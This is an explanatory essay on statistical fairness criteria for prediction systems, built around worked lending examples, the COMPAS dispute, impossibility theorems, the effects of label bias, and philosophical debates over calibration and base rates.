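| Rate on recorded outcomes | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 600/1,000 = 60% | 500/1,000 = 50% | Violates demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 480/600 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | Satisfies equal opportunity |
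| False positive rate | 120/400 = 30% | 100/500 = 20% | Violates equalized odds |
| Approvals that are right | 480/600 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | Satisfies predictive parity |

The lender would pass the American "80 per cent rule", a looser test of approval rates, because group B's rate is 83 per cent of group A's.

Calibration depends on the scores. Suppose the system gives 0.8 to everyone it approves, 0.3 to the people it refuses in group A and 0.2 to the people it refuses in group B. These scores are calibrated, because 120 of the 400 people refused in group A repay, as do 100 of the 500 refused in group B. If the system instead gave 0.25 to everyone it refused, it would still satisfy predictive parity but would no longer be calibrated.

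### The COMPAS dispute

The choice between these definitions became a public controversy in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* studied people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 in 2013 and 2014. It treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked who was arrested again within two years.

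| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity because its higher-risk labels were correct at similar rates for both groups.

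Both sides calculated correctly. COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 Black and 349 White defendants as higher risk. ProPublica divided these figures by the number of defendants in each group who were not arrested again, which gives 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for White defendants. Predictive parity instead requires dividing them by the number in each group who were labelled higher risk. This gives 37 and 41 per cent, so by that measure the labels were wrong slightly more often for White defendants.

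ProPublica answered that Northpointe's figures might satisfy its customers, mainly judges, but that the results looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each side could claim to treat like cases alike. ProPublica considered people alike if they behaved the same way afterwards, while Northpointe considered them alike if they had the same score.

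The error rates also differed at cut-offs higher than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. A more serious problem was that ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction also changes the share of higher-risk labels that were right, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of ProPublica's complaint.

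### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Her argument starts from the error table. In a group of N people with base rate p, a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR,

right approvals = N × p × TPR

wrong approvals = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approvals that are right. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong approvals for each right one. Setting this equal to the ratio of the two lines above and solving for the false positive rate gives

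FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For the lender, this becomes

group A: 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.30

group B: 1.0 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

Only the factor that contains the base rate differs between the groups, so it accounts for the whole gap. The lender could raise group B's false positive rate to 30 per cent by approving 50 more defaulters, but then only 400 of its 550 approvals, or 73 per cent, would go to borrowers who repay. Similarly, if COMPAS had had the same true positive rate and predictive value for White defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for White defendants would have been 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants.

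So when base rates differ, a system that satisfies predictive parity can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The formula allows an exception if positive predictions are never wrong, as with a perfect predictor, because both groups' false positive rates are then zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. They replaced equal error rates with the requirement that the average score among people who repay be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who default. Scores can meet both conditions and be calibrated within groups only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

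To see why, let x be the average score of a group's repayers and y the average score of its defaulters. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

and therefore, unless x is 1,

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If calibrated scores have the same average for repayers in both groups, and the same average for defaulters, then the groups must have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect and every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter 0. The lender's scores are calibrated, but repayers average 0.70 in group A and 0.68 in group B, while defaulters average 0.45 and 0.32. The theorem applies to any calibrated scores, whether they come from human judges or programs.

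Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, then

difference in approval rates = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

When base rates differ, this is zero only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, as a lottery would.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) generalises these results. When base rates differ, no informative score satisfies more than one of three criteria unless it predicts perfectly: demographic parity at every threshold, equalized odds at every threshold, and the requirement that a given score mean the same in both groups. Researchers had found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

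The theorem in the paper's title is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. If the data on two groups differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference, even when the groups have equal base rates. But the theorem's definition of a violation includes a difference in the average of almost any function of people's features, and many such differences would give nobody a reason to complain.

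### One threshold, different error rates

A lender can hold everyone to the same standard and still have unequal error rates. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 for both groups produces the decisions in the table, including false positive rates of 30 and 20 per cent. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a lender applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates also reflect decisions about people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

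Predictive parity has the same problem. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent. In one group, the approved applicants all have a 90 per cent chance, and in the other they all have a 60 per cent chance. An auditor who saw repayment rates of 90 and 60 per cent might wrongly conclude that the lender had set a higher bar for the first group. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that comparing success rates alone can be misleading in practice.

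Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of White defendants for violent offences. They assumed society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone whose risk is above 25 per cent. Under this assumption, the best way to equalise false positive rates was to set the threshold at 17 per cent for White defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. A court would then detain a White defendant with a 20 per cent risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk.

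A program can have a higher false positive rate for one group without having worse information about that group. In the same data, the researchers' model distinguished future violent offenders from other people about equally well in both groups. Given a random pair of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, it scored the reoffender higher 76 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 75 per cent for White defendants. When the researchers deliberately made the Black defendants' scores less informative, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell, but it matched the White rate only when the model ranked such pairs correctly 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

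A group's false positive rate can also fall when its members are worse off. Suppose prosecutors start charging many Black people with minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The number of defendants wrongly detained stays the same, but the number who would not commit violent crimes grows, so the rate falls.

These arguments show that unequal error rates are weak evidence of unequal standards, but not that a single threshold is always fair. If the scores overstate one group's risk, its members reach the threshold at a lower actual risk than other people do, so they face a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that the costs of detention might differ between groups, which could justify different thresholds.

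### How large the conflict is

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, but a regulator might accept small gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting their three fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How near depends on the size of the gaps allowed.

The lender could narrow the gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and shares of right approvals to five percentage points or less by approving 35 of the 500 refused people in group B at random. On average, 7 of them would repay and 28 would default. The true positive rate would then be 81 per cent in group B and 80 per cent in group A, the false positive rate 26 and 30 per cent, and the share of right approvals 76 and 80 per cent. Approval rates would still differ by 6.5 points.

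In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for such compromises more generally. With a tolerance of five points, they found solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were close to 50 per cent. In five real datasets, they tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people, and found solutions for all but three. However, their search program used everyone's actual outcome to choose whom to select. The results therefore show that suitable selections exist, but don't show that a model could find them before the outcomes were known.

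Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact formula for scores that are calibrated across the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. They combine the gaps in calibration and in average scores into one weighted sum:

total unfairness = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

The mean squared error between the lender's calibrated scores and the outcomes, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0, is 0.17. Group A makes up 54.5 per cent of all recorded repayers and 44.4 per cent of all recorded defaulters, a difference of 0.101, so the total is 0.17 × 0.101, or about 0.017. If better information halved the error, the total would halve too. An adjustment that left the error unchanged could only reduce one kind of unfairness by increasing another.

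Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge. A more accurate system has a smaller total, but a particular gap can still grow.

### Comparing individuals

All these definitions average over groups, so a lender can satisfy them while mistreating particular people. For example, it could achieve demographic parity by approving the best applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore propose that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. For a decision to approve or refuse a loan, their condition is

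|P(x is approved) − P(y is approved)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of applicants x and y. Here d(x, y) measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of this decision, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest possible difference. If it is 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

This condition rules out some ordinary thresholds. Suppose d is the difference between two people's chances of repaying, and the lender approves everyone whose chance is at least 80 per cent. Applicants with chances of 79 and 81 per cent differ by only 0.02, but the first is certain to be refused and the second to get a loan. To satisfy the condition, the lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually and decide some cases at random.

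The value judgment lies in the choice of d, the measure of how similar two people are. An applicant whose salary is low because of discrimination could count as similar to other people on the same salary, or to people who earn what he would have earned without discrimination. Dwork and colleagues allow for such adjustments, and compare them to the way some college admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

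## What each fairness definition assumes about bias in the data

Dwork and colleagues' condition depends on how similar two applicants really are, but a lender can compare only what its records contain. Most group definitions have the same problem, because an auditor who calculates true positive rates or the share of approvals that were correct relies on recorded outcomes. Demographic parity avoids the problem only by ignoring outcomes. Choosing a definition therefore involves assuming how far the records can be trusted. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, formalized these assumptions and called them worldviews.

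### Three spaces and two worldviews

The framework describes the same people in three ways. The construct space contains the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as creditworthiness, and a distance between each pair of people that correctly measures how much they differ for that decision. The observed space contains what the records show about these people. For example, a college may want to admit applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but has to rely on their answers to a questionnaire. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as approval or refusal.

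"What you see is what you get" is the worldview that the records closely match the construct. For every two people x and y,

|true distance between x and y − recorded distance between x and y| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The condition concerns differences between people. If the records made everyone's chance of repaying look ten percentage points too low, the lender's estimates would be biased but the distances between applicants would still be right.

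"We're all equal" is the view that groups do not differ in the construct space. Individuals may differ greatly, but each group contains nearly the same mixture of people. This view includes no assumption about the records, but people who hold it usually also suspect structural bias, meaning that the records distort differences between groups more than differences within them. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African-American students.

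The two worldviews are both true if the groups are equal and the records are accurate, and both false if the records exaggerate a real difference. They contradict each other only when the records show a difference between the groups, which is when people usually argue about fairness.

### What each worldview guarantees

Friedler and colleagues define a process as "fair" if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. They define it as "non-discriminatory" if it does not shift groups relative to one another between the construct space and the decisions.

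Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, a lender can guarantee fairness by treating people with similar records similarly. Suppose two applicants truly differ by 0.02, the records distort that difference by at most 0.01, and the program distorts it by at most another 0.01. The errors add, so the decisions differ by at most 0.04. Like Dwork and colleagues' condition, this guarantee requires a graduated chance of approval rather than a plain yes or no.

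Under the "we're all equal" assumption, the two groups are alike in the construct space. A lender can therefore guarantee non-discrimination by giving both groups the same distribution of decisions, which for loans means demographic parity. The groups are then alike in the decision space too, so the process as a whole has not created a difference between them. This holds even if the records badly distort the groups.

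Each method can fail if the other's assumption about the records is true. Suppose the records are accurate, and the average chance of repaying is 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B. To approve both groups at the same rate, the lender must generally accept a lower chance of repaying from applicants in group B, so two applicants with the same chance can get different decisions. Suppose instead that both averages are 0.60 but the records show 0.50 for group B. A lender that treats people according to their records will then penalise group B for an error in the records. The records look the same in both situations, so no single method can be right in both.

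If the true average for group B is 0.55, neither guarantee applies. Decisions that follow the records would put group B too far behind group A. Equal approval rates would ignore a real difference between the groups, and Friedler and colleagues count that as discrimination against group A.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use a simpler criterion to connect the worldviews with particular definitions of fairness. A lender amplifies a disparity if

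|approval rate in A − approval rate in B| > |true repayment rate in A − true repayment rate in B|

On this view, a real difference in repayment can justify an equally large difference in approvals, but not a larger one. They say a worldview supports a fairness definition if two conditions hold under that worldview. A lender that satisfies the definition never amplifies a disparity, and a perfect lender, which approves exactly the people who would repay, satisfies the definition.

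Demographic parity always prevents amplification because it makes the left-hand side zero. If we're all equal, a perfect lender also satisfies it, because equal shares of both groups would repay. If the groups differ, a perfect lender fails the test. The highest accuracy a lender can then reach under demographic parity, averaged over the two groups, is

1 − (difference in true repayment rates) / 2

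With true rates of 0.60 and 0.50, that is 95 per cent. Enforcing equal rates can also create legal risk. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because scores differed by race.

Equalized odds fits the other worldview. If a lender satisfies it, the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by a factor of at most 1, so approval rates cannot differ by more than base rates do. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly also satisfies equalized odds. But these base rates are the recorded ones. Suppose our lender satisfied equalized odds on its faulty records by approving 80 per cent of recorded repayers and 30 per cent of recorded defaulters in each group. It would approve 600 people in group A and 550 in group B. This five-point gap is smaller than the recorded gap of ten points but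 larger than the true gap, which is zero.

Predictive parity does not limit amplification under either worldview. Suppose the records are correct, and 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B would repay. A lender could make these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 990, of whom 595 repay | 10, of whom 6 repay |
| Refused | 10, of whom 5 repay | 990, of whom 494 repay |

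In each group, about 60 per cent of approved people and half of refused people repay. The lender therefore satisfies even Yeom and Tschantz's stricter version of predictive parity, which also compares repayment among the people refused. Yet the groups' approval rates differ by 98 percentage points, while their repayment rates differ by 10.

A defender of predictive parity could reply that a gap in approvals is acceptable without a matching gap in repayment, as long as the lender applies one standard to everyone. The earlier lender used the same threshold for both groups but approved nobody in group B because it had little credit history for them. By Yeom and Tschantz's criterion, it amplified a disparity. Whether it acted wrongly depends on whether fairness concerns the standard or the result, and the criterion assumes it concerns the result.

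A system that avoids amplification can still be unfair. If half of each group would repay, a lender could approve exactly those who would repay in group A and exactly those who would default in group B. The approval rates would be equal, but every decision about group B would be wrong. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat the criterion as a way to detect one kind of problem, not as proof that a system does not discriminate.

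### Between the two worldviews

Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to hold in practice, so they propose a family of intermediate ones with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

true gap between groups = α × recorded gap

The matching test requires the gap in approval rates to be no larger than α times the recorded gap. If the recorded gap is ten points and α is 0.4, the true gap is four points, and approval rates may differ by at most four points. The test is demographic parity when α is 0. When α is 1, it is easier to pass than equalized odds because it limits only the overall gap in approval rates.

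If the lender in this example set α to 0 instead of the correct 0.4, its accuracy could not exceed 98 per cent. If it set α to 0.8, its approval rates could differ by eight points, twice the true gap. The lender cannot determine the right value from its own records. Yeom and Tschantz would leave that to social research and public dialogue.

The parameter also covers only records that exaggerate the gap or get it right, but records can understate it too. In the police data on violent incidents discussed earlier, officers made arrests in a smaller share of cases with Black offenders than with White ones. If Black people in some area had committed more of these offences per person, arrest records would have understated the difference, and α would have to be greater than 1.

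### The lending example checked against the truth

According to its records, the lender approves 80 per cent of repayers in each group. But group B's actual true positive rate depends on how many of the 100 good borrowers misrecorded in that group the lender approves.

Suppose the 100 group B borrowers who repaid but were recorded as defaulters have features similar to those of actual defaulters. This could happen if they borrow informally, because the loans missing from the outcome records would also be missing from the credit histories the system uses. The system approves one in five recorded defaulters in group B, so it approves 20 of the 100. Suppose instead that a clerk mixed up files at random, so the mistakes are unrelated to the borrowers' features. The 100 then have features similar to those of group B's other repayers, and the system approves 80 of them.

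| | Group A | Group B on the records | Group B in truth, if 20 are approved | Group B in truth, if 80 are approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 480/600 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | 420/600 = 70% | 480/600 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 120/400 = 30% | 100/500 = 20% | 80/400 = 20% | 20/400 = 5% |
| Approvals that are right | 480/600 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | 420/500 = 84% | 480/500 = 96% |

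In the first case, a good borrower in group B is less likely to get a loan than one in group A, and the auditor's figures don't show this. In the second case, the true positive rates really are equal, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity. But it violates equalized odds, by more than the records show, because it approves only 5 per cent of group B's defaulters. In both cases, 60 per cent of each group would repay, but the lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, so it amplifies a disparity. A test for demographic parity would have revealed that gap even if all the repayment records were wrong, because it compares only approval rates.

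*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same difficulty for programs that outline objects in images and calls it the "biased ruler effect". When the researchers measured the gap between groups against faulty outlines, they got its size wrong, so an engineer who closed the measured gap could have widened the real one.

If the lender approves k of the 100 misrecorded borrowers, group B's true positive rate is (400 + k)/600, which lies between 67 and 83 per cent. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive such limits for several measures of fairness and apply them to COMPAS. According to one popular interpretation of the COMPAS dispute, error rates differed between the two groups only because rearrest rates did. The disparities might then disappear if the groups really reoffended equally often.

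To test this, they assumed that the rearrest rate for Black defendants matched their true reoffending rate, and that another 12 per cent of White defendants had reoffended without being caught, which makes the true rates equal. With ProPublica's figures, their formulas give a false positive rate for White defendants of between about 5 and 29 per cent, still well below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. The false negative rate for White defendants is between about 37 and 60 per cent, still above the 28 per cent for Black defendants. In most of the possible cases, the disparities were larger than the recorded ones. Assuming that the groups reoffend at equal rates therefore does not resolve ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, at least at ProPublica's cut-off.

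Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied how such errors affect training. In seven datasets, they changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, trained models on the result and tested them on unaltered data. The false labels affected the group's true positive rate more than removing its members from the training data did. The test itself assumes that the original labels are correct, which is doubtful for COMPAS, one of the seven datasets.

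### Belief or value commitment

Friedler and colleagues let "we're all equal" be read as either a belief about the world or a decision about how to treat people. In the second reading, groups may differ in the construct space, but the decision maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

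However, evidence about repayment can refute only one of the two readings. Suppose the lender traced every informal loan and found that only half of group B repays. That would refute the belief that the groups repay equally often, but not the view that the lender should disregard the difference because an injustice caused it. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) comes close to this second position. It proposes basing decisions on the features people would have in a world where belonging to a protected group had no effect on their other features. Records of actual repayment cannot show that this is the wrong world to aim for.

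Even when read as a factual claim, "what you see is what you get" depends on a value judgment, because somebody must first choose the construct, the quality the data are supposed to measure. A college might want to admit people based on what they have achieved by the time they apply, based on the potential they were born with, or as if they all had the same class background. Exam results may measure achievement well but potential poorly, so the claim could be true for one college and false for another that uses the same exam.

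Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, show how much can depend on this choice. They consider software that predicts which students will struggle, so that a university can help them. They accept that grading may be biased, but still adopt the "what you see is what you get" worldview, because earlier grades explain final grades once teachers have awarded them. This is reasonable if the construct is the final grade. But they also describe the construct as the grade a student should have received, free from discrimination. In that case, biased grading makes their worldview false and weakens their case for equalized odds.

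Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that people who prefer different measures of fairness need not hold conflicting principles. The apparent conflict comes from their unstated moral and empirical assumptions. In his lending example, women have a lower recorded repayment rate than men. One explanation is that lenders gave men more leeway over late payments, which would make the records misleading. Another is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case, the records are accurate, but the difference may still be unjust.

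Better data could show which explanation is right. But even with that data and everyone's assumptions stated, some disagreements about principle would remain, such as whether the lender should compensate for the costs of single parenthood.

### Moral reasons for equal rates

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) examines whether demographic parity could be justified when the records are accurate. It points out that "fairness" and "non-discrimination" in Friedler and colleagues' framework are mathematical properties, so proving that a method guarantees them does not show that anyone ought to use it.

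They add a fourth space, for the potential people are born with. Life's bias, as they call it, comes between potential and ability and includes the effects of family, schooling and money. Two groups could have the same potential but different abilities by the time they apply for a job, and correcting every error in the records would not close that gap in ability.

Their argument for equal rates in such a case is an analogy. It seems unfair for faulty records to disadvantage applicants, because applicants are not responsible for the faults. They are not responsible for the circumstances in which they grew up either. If lack of responsibility makes the first disadvantage unfair, it should count against the second too.

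The argument needs a limit, because not every influence on people's abilities is unjust. Some parents read their children bedtime stories, perhaps more often in some cultures than others. Luck egalitarians, who think people should not be worse off through bad luck, may object to the resulting advantage, but many people would not. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider a narrower rule that demographic parity is right if and only if groups have equal potential and either faulty measurement or unjust circumstances have created the difference between them. They use two imagined cases to reject this rule as well.

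In one case, all babies are equally likely to have a severe disorder unless their mothers breathe in pollution during pregnancy, which raises the risk. Discrimination has forced many mothers in the green group to live near chemical factories, so more of their babies have the disorder. A treatment before birth cures it but gives the child regular migraines. Using a test that is never wrong, doctors treat every baby who has the disorder and no others. They therefore treat a larger share of babies in the green group than in the orange group. This violates demographic parity, and discrimination caused the difference. But equalising the rates would mean leaving a sick baby untreated or giving a healthy one migraines. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has grounds to complain about the unequal rates.

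The case is convincing, but it depends on everyone wanting the accurate decision. Dunkelau and Duong's university is similar, since a student who would pass anyway gains little from a warning. A loan is different, because many applicants who would default still want one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that other decisions can also harm the people who seem to benefit, as when a university admits a student to a course that is too hard for her. A defaulter may likewise be worse off for having borrowed. But a lender has no perfect test, and a good borrower whom it refuses has an obvious reason to prefer a different decision.

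In their other case, rescuers send drones to save people from a flood. The orange group lives mostly in a crowded city and the green group mostly in the suburbs, because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. A drone saves more people in the city, so the plan that saves the most lives gives orange people ten times the green group's chance of rescue. The records contain no error, and no injustice caused the pattern. But everyone needs rescue equally, and Hertweck and colleagues think this gives the rescuers a reason to make the chances more equal. They accept that the number of lives saved also matters and that this case is less decisive than the other.

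Broome's principle applies to flood victims because they have the same need whichever group they belong to. But if only people who can repay have a claim to a loan, groups with different true repayment rates each have a different share of people with a claim, and equal approval rates would need some other justification.

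## Whether statistical definitions capture fairness

Suppose an auditor with accurate records finds that a lender's false positive rate is higher for one group than for another. She can conclude from this gap alone that the lender is unfair only if equal false positive rates are necessary for fairness. If they are not, the gap might still be a reason to investigate, or it might have no bearing on fairness. Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying any statistical definition is necessary for fairness.

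### Coins and rooms

A single fair system that violates a definition shows that the definition is not necessary for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines a program that predicts coin tosses. Each person is randomly given a weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The program uses the number on each label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method would do as well on average. Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair and, in particular, treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

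Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Got heads (base rate) | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
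| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Heads predictions that were right | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The program violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because coins labelled 0.75 land heads three times out of four in either room. The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even and so harder to predict. The two rooms have equal base rates, so the cause can't be the unequal base rates that drive the impossibility theorems. The program gets 12 of the 40 tosses wrong, but nobody could expect to do better.

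In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example covers only an unusual kind of prediction. Someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a lender can't lend to the same applicant a thousand times, so it looks at what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally because people have a right to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh that right. For example, a driver has more reason to object if a car insurer bases her premium on the accident records of other people her age than if it uses her own record.

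On this view, predictions from other people's data need a special justification, such as preventing serious harm. Equal error rates could be part of that justification, since they would keep mistakes from falling disproportionately on one group. Viganò and colleagues argue only that, for most real systems, the coin example leaves open whether any statistical definition is necessary for fairness. They don't claim to have shown that one is.

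Hedden has a second version of the example that is harder to answer in this way. It assigns loan applicants to two rooms at random and uses any program whose scores match people's real chances of repaying. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the program treats nobody unfairly because of their room, even if it learned from other people's records.

A better reply is that race, unlike room assignment, has a history of oppression behind it and influences the features that programs use. Hedden acknowledges this difference but thinks it doesn't affect his argument, because one counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is true if the definition is meant to apply to every way of grouping people. But someone could require equal error rates only between groups with such a history, and the rooms would not be a counterexample to that requirement.

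### What a calibrated score means

Calibration within groups is the only criterion that the example does not rule out, but this does not prove that fairness requires it. Hedden finds the requirement plausible because, without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities for people in different groups. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes a college whose applicants receive scores from 1 to 10. If 70 per cent of men with a score of 7 would graduate but only 60 per cent of women with that score would, the admissions committee would have a reason to prefer the men.

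Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness, because people don't usually think ordinary hiring is unfairly biased when it lacks calibration. Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins are unlabelled, but everyone knows that those in room A land heads 10 per cent of the time and those in room B 30 per cent. The only way to give calibrated scores in each room is to base them on the room.

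*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that calibration can't ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equal-sized groups has a risk score of 8 out of 10. The table gives the share of each group that had the predicted outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
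| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race and by age, because the average is 80 per cent for Black people, White people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. But the average is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is a 20-year-old White woman. Her probability is 80 per cent judged by her race or age, 67.5 per cent judged by her sex, and 70 per cent judged by all three. Deciding which group to use is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Anyone who says that calibration by race gives Emily's score the same meaning as a Black man's assumes that race is the right group to use for both.

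Calibrating scores for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group as the people the program got wrong. Hu also points out that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up the probabilities directly and would not need the reassurance of calibration. A defender could claim only that scores mean the same thing on average, which Hu thinks would be little comfort to Emily.

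The argument refutes the claim that a judge or lender can use calibration to interpret one person's score, but calibration can still be useful. If people in group B with a score of 0.7 repay 80 per cent of the time, a lender using that score underestimates them as a group, even though it can't tell which of them it has misjudged. Hu leaves open other justifications for calibration, including its use as a diagnostic.

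### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a different criterion, base rate tracking, which compares each group's average score with its base rate. As Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, define it, it requires that

average score in A − base rate in A = average score in B − base rate in B

This test requires a program to treat groups differently only as far as they really differ. Calibrated scores always pass because their average equals the base rate. In the lending example, the average scores are 0.60 and 0.50, which match the recorded repayment rates. But if the auditor knew that both groups really repay 60 per cent of the time, she would find that the scores fail by ten percentage points.

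COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, does badly on this test. If its "higher risk" label counts as a score of 1 and any other result as 0, the average score for Black defendants in ProPublica's figures is about 7 percentage points above their rearrest rate, while that for White defendants is about 5 points below theirs. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a study devoted to this criterion, also found significant deviations.

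Eva denies that calibration is necessary. Hu reports his example of a program that gives drivers a risk score from their credit record alone, where the four groups are equally large:

| Drivers | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so the program satisfies base rate tracking. It violates calibration by age, because a score of 5 per cent corresponds to a higher risk among young drivers than among old ones. Eva considers the program fair to both age groups, because it disadvantages old drivers with good credit but favours those with bad credit. Hu disagrees, because an old driver with good credit gains nothing from a mistake in someone else's favour. Credit records are also unrelated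 to risk among young drivers, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also disputes Eva's claim that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier, using Schauer's example of airports that scan everyone's bags. The example is more convincing about decisions than about scores, because an airport could estimate passengers' risks accurately and still decide to search everyone.

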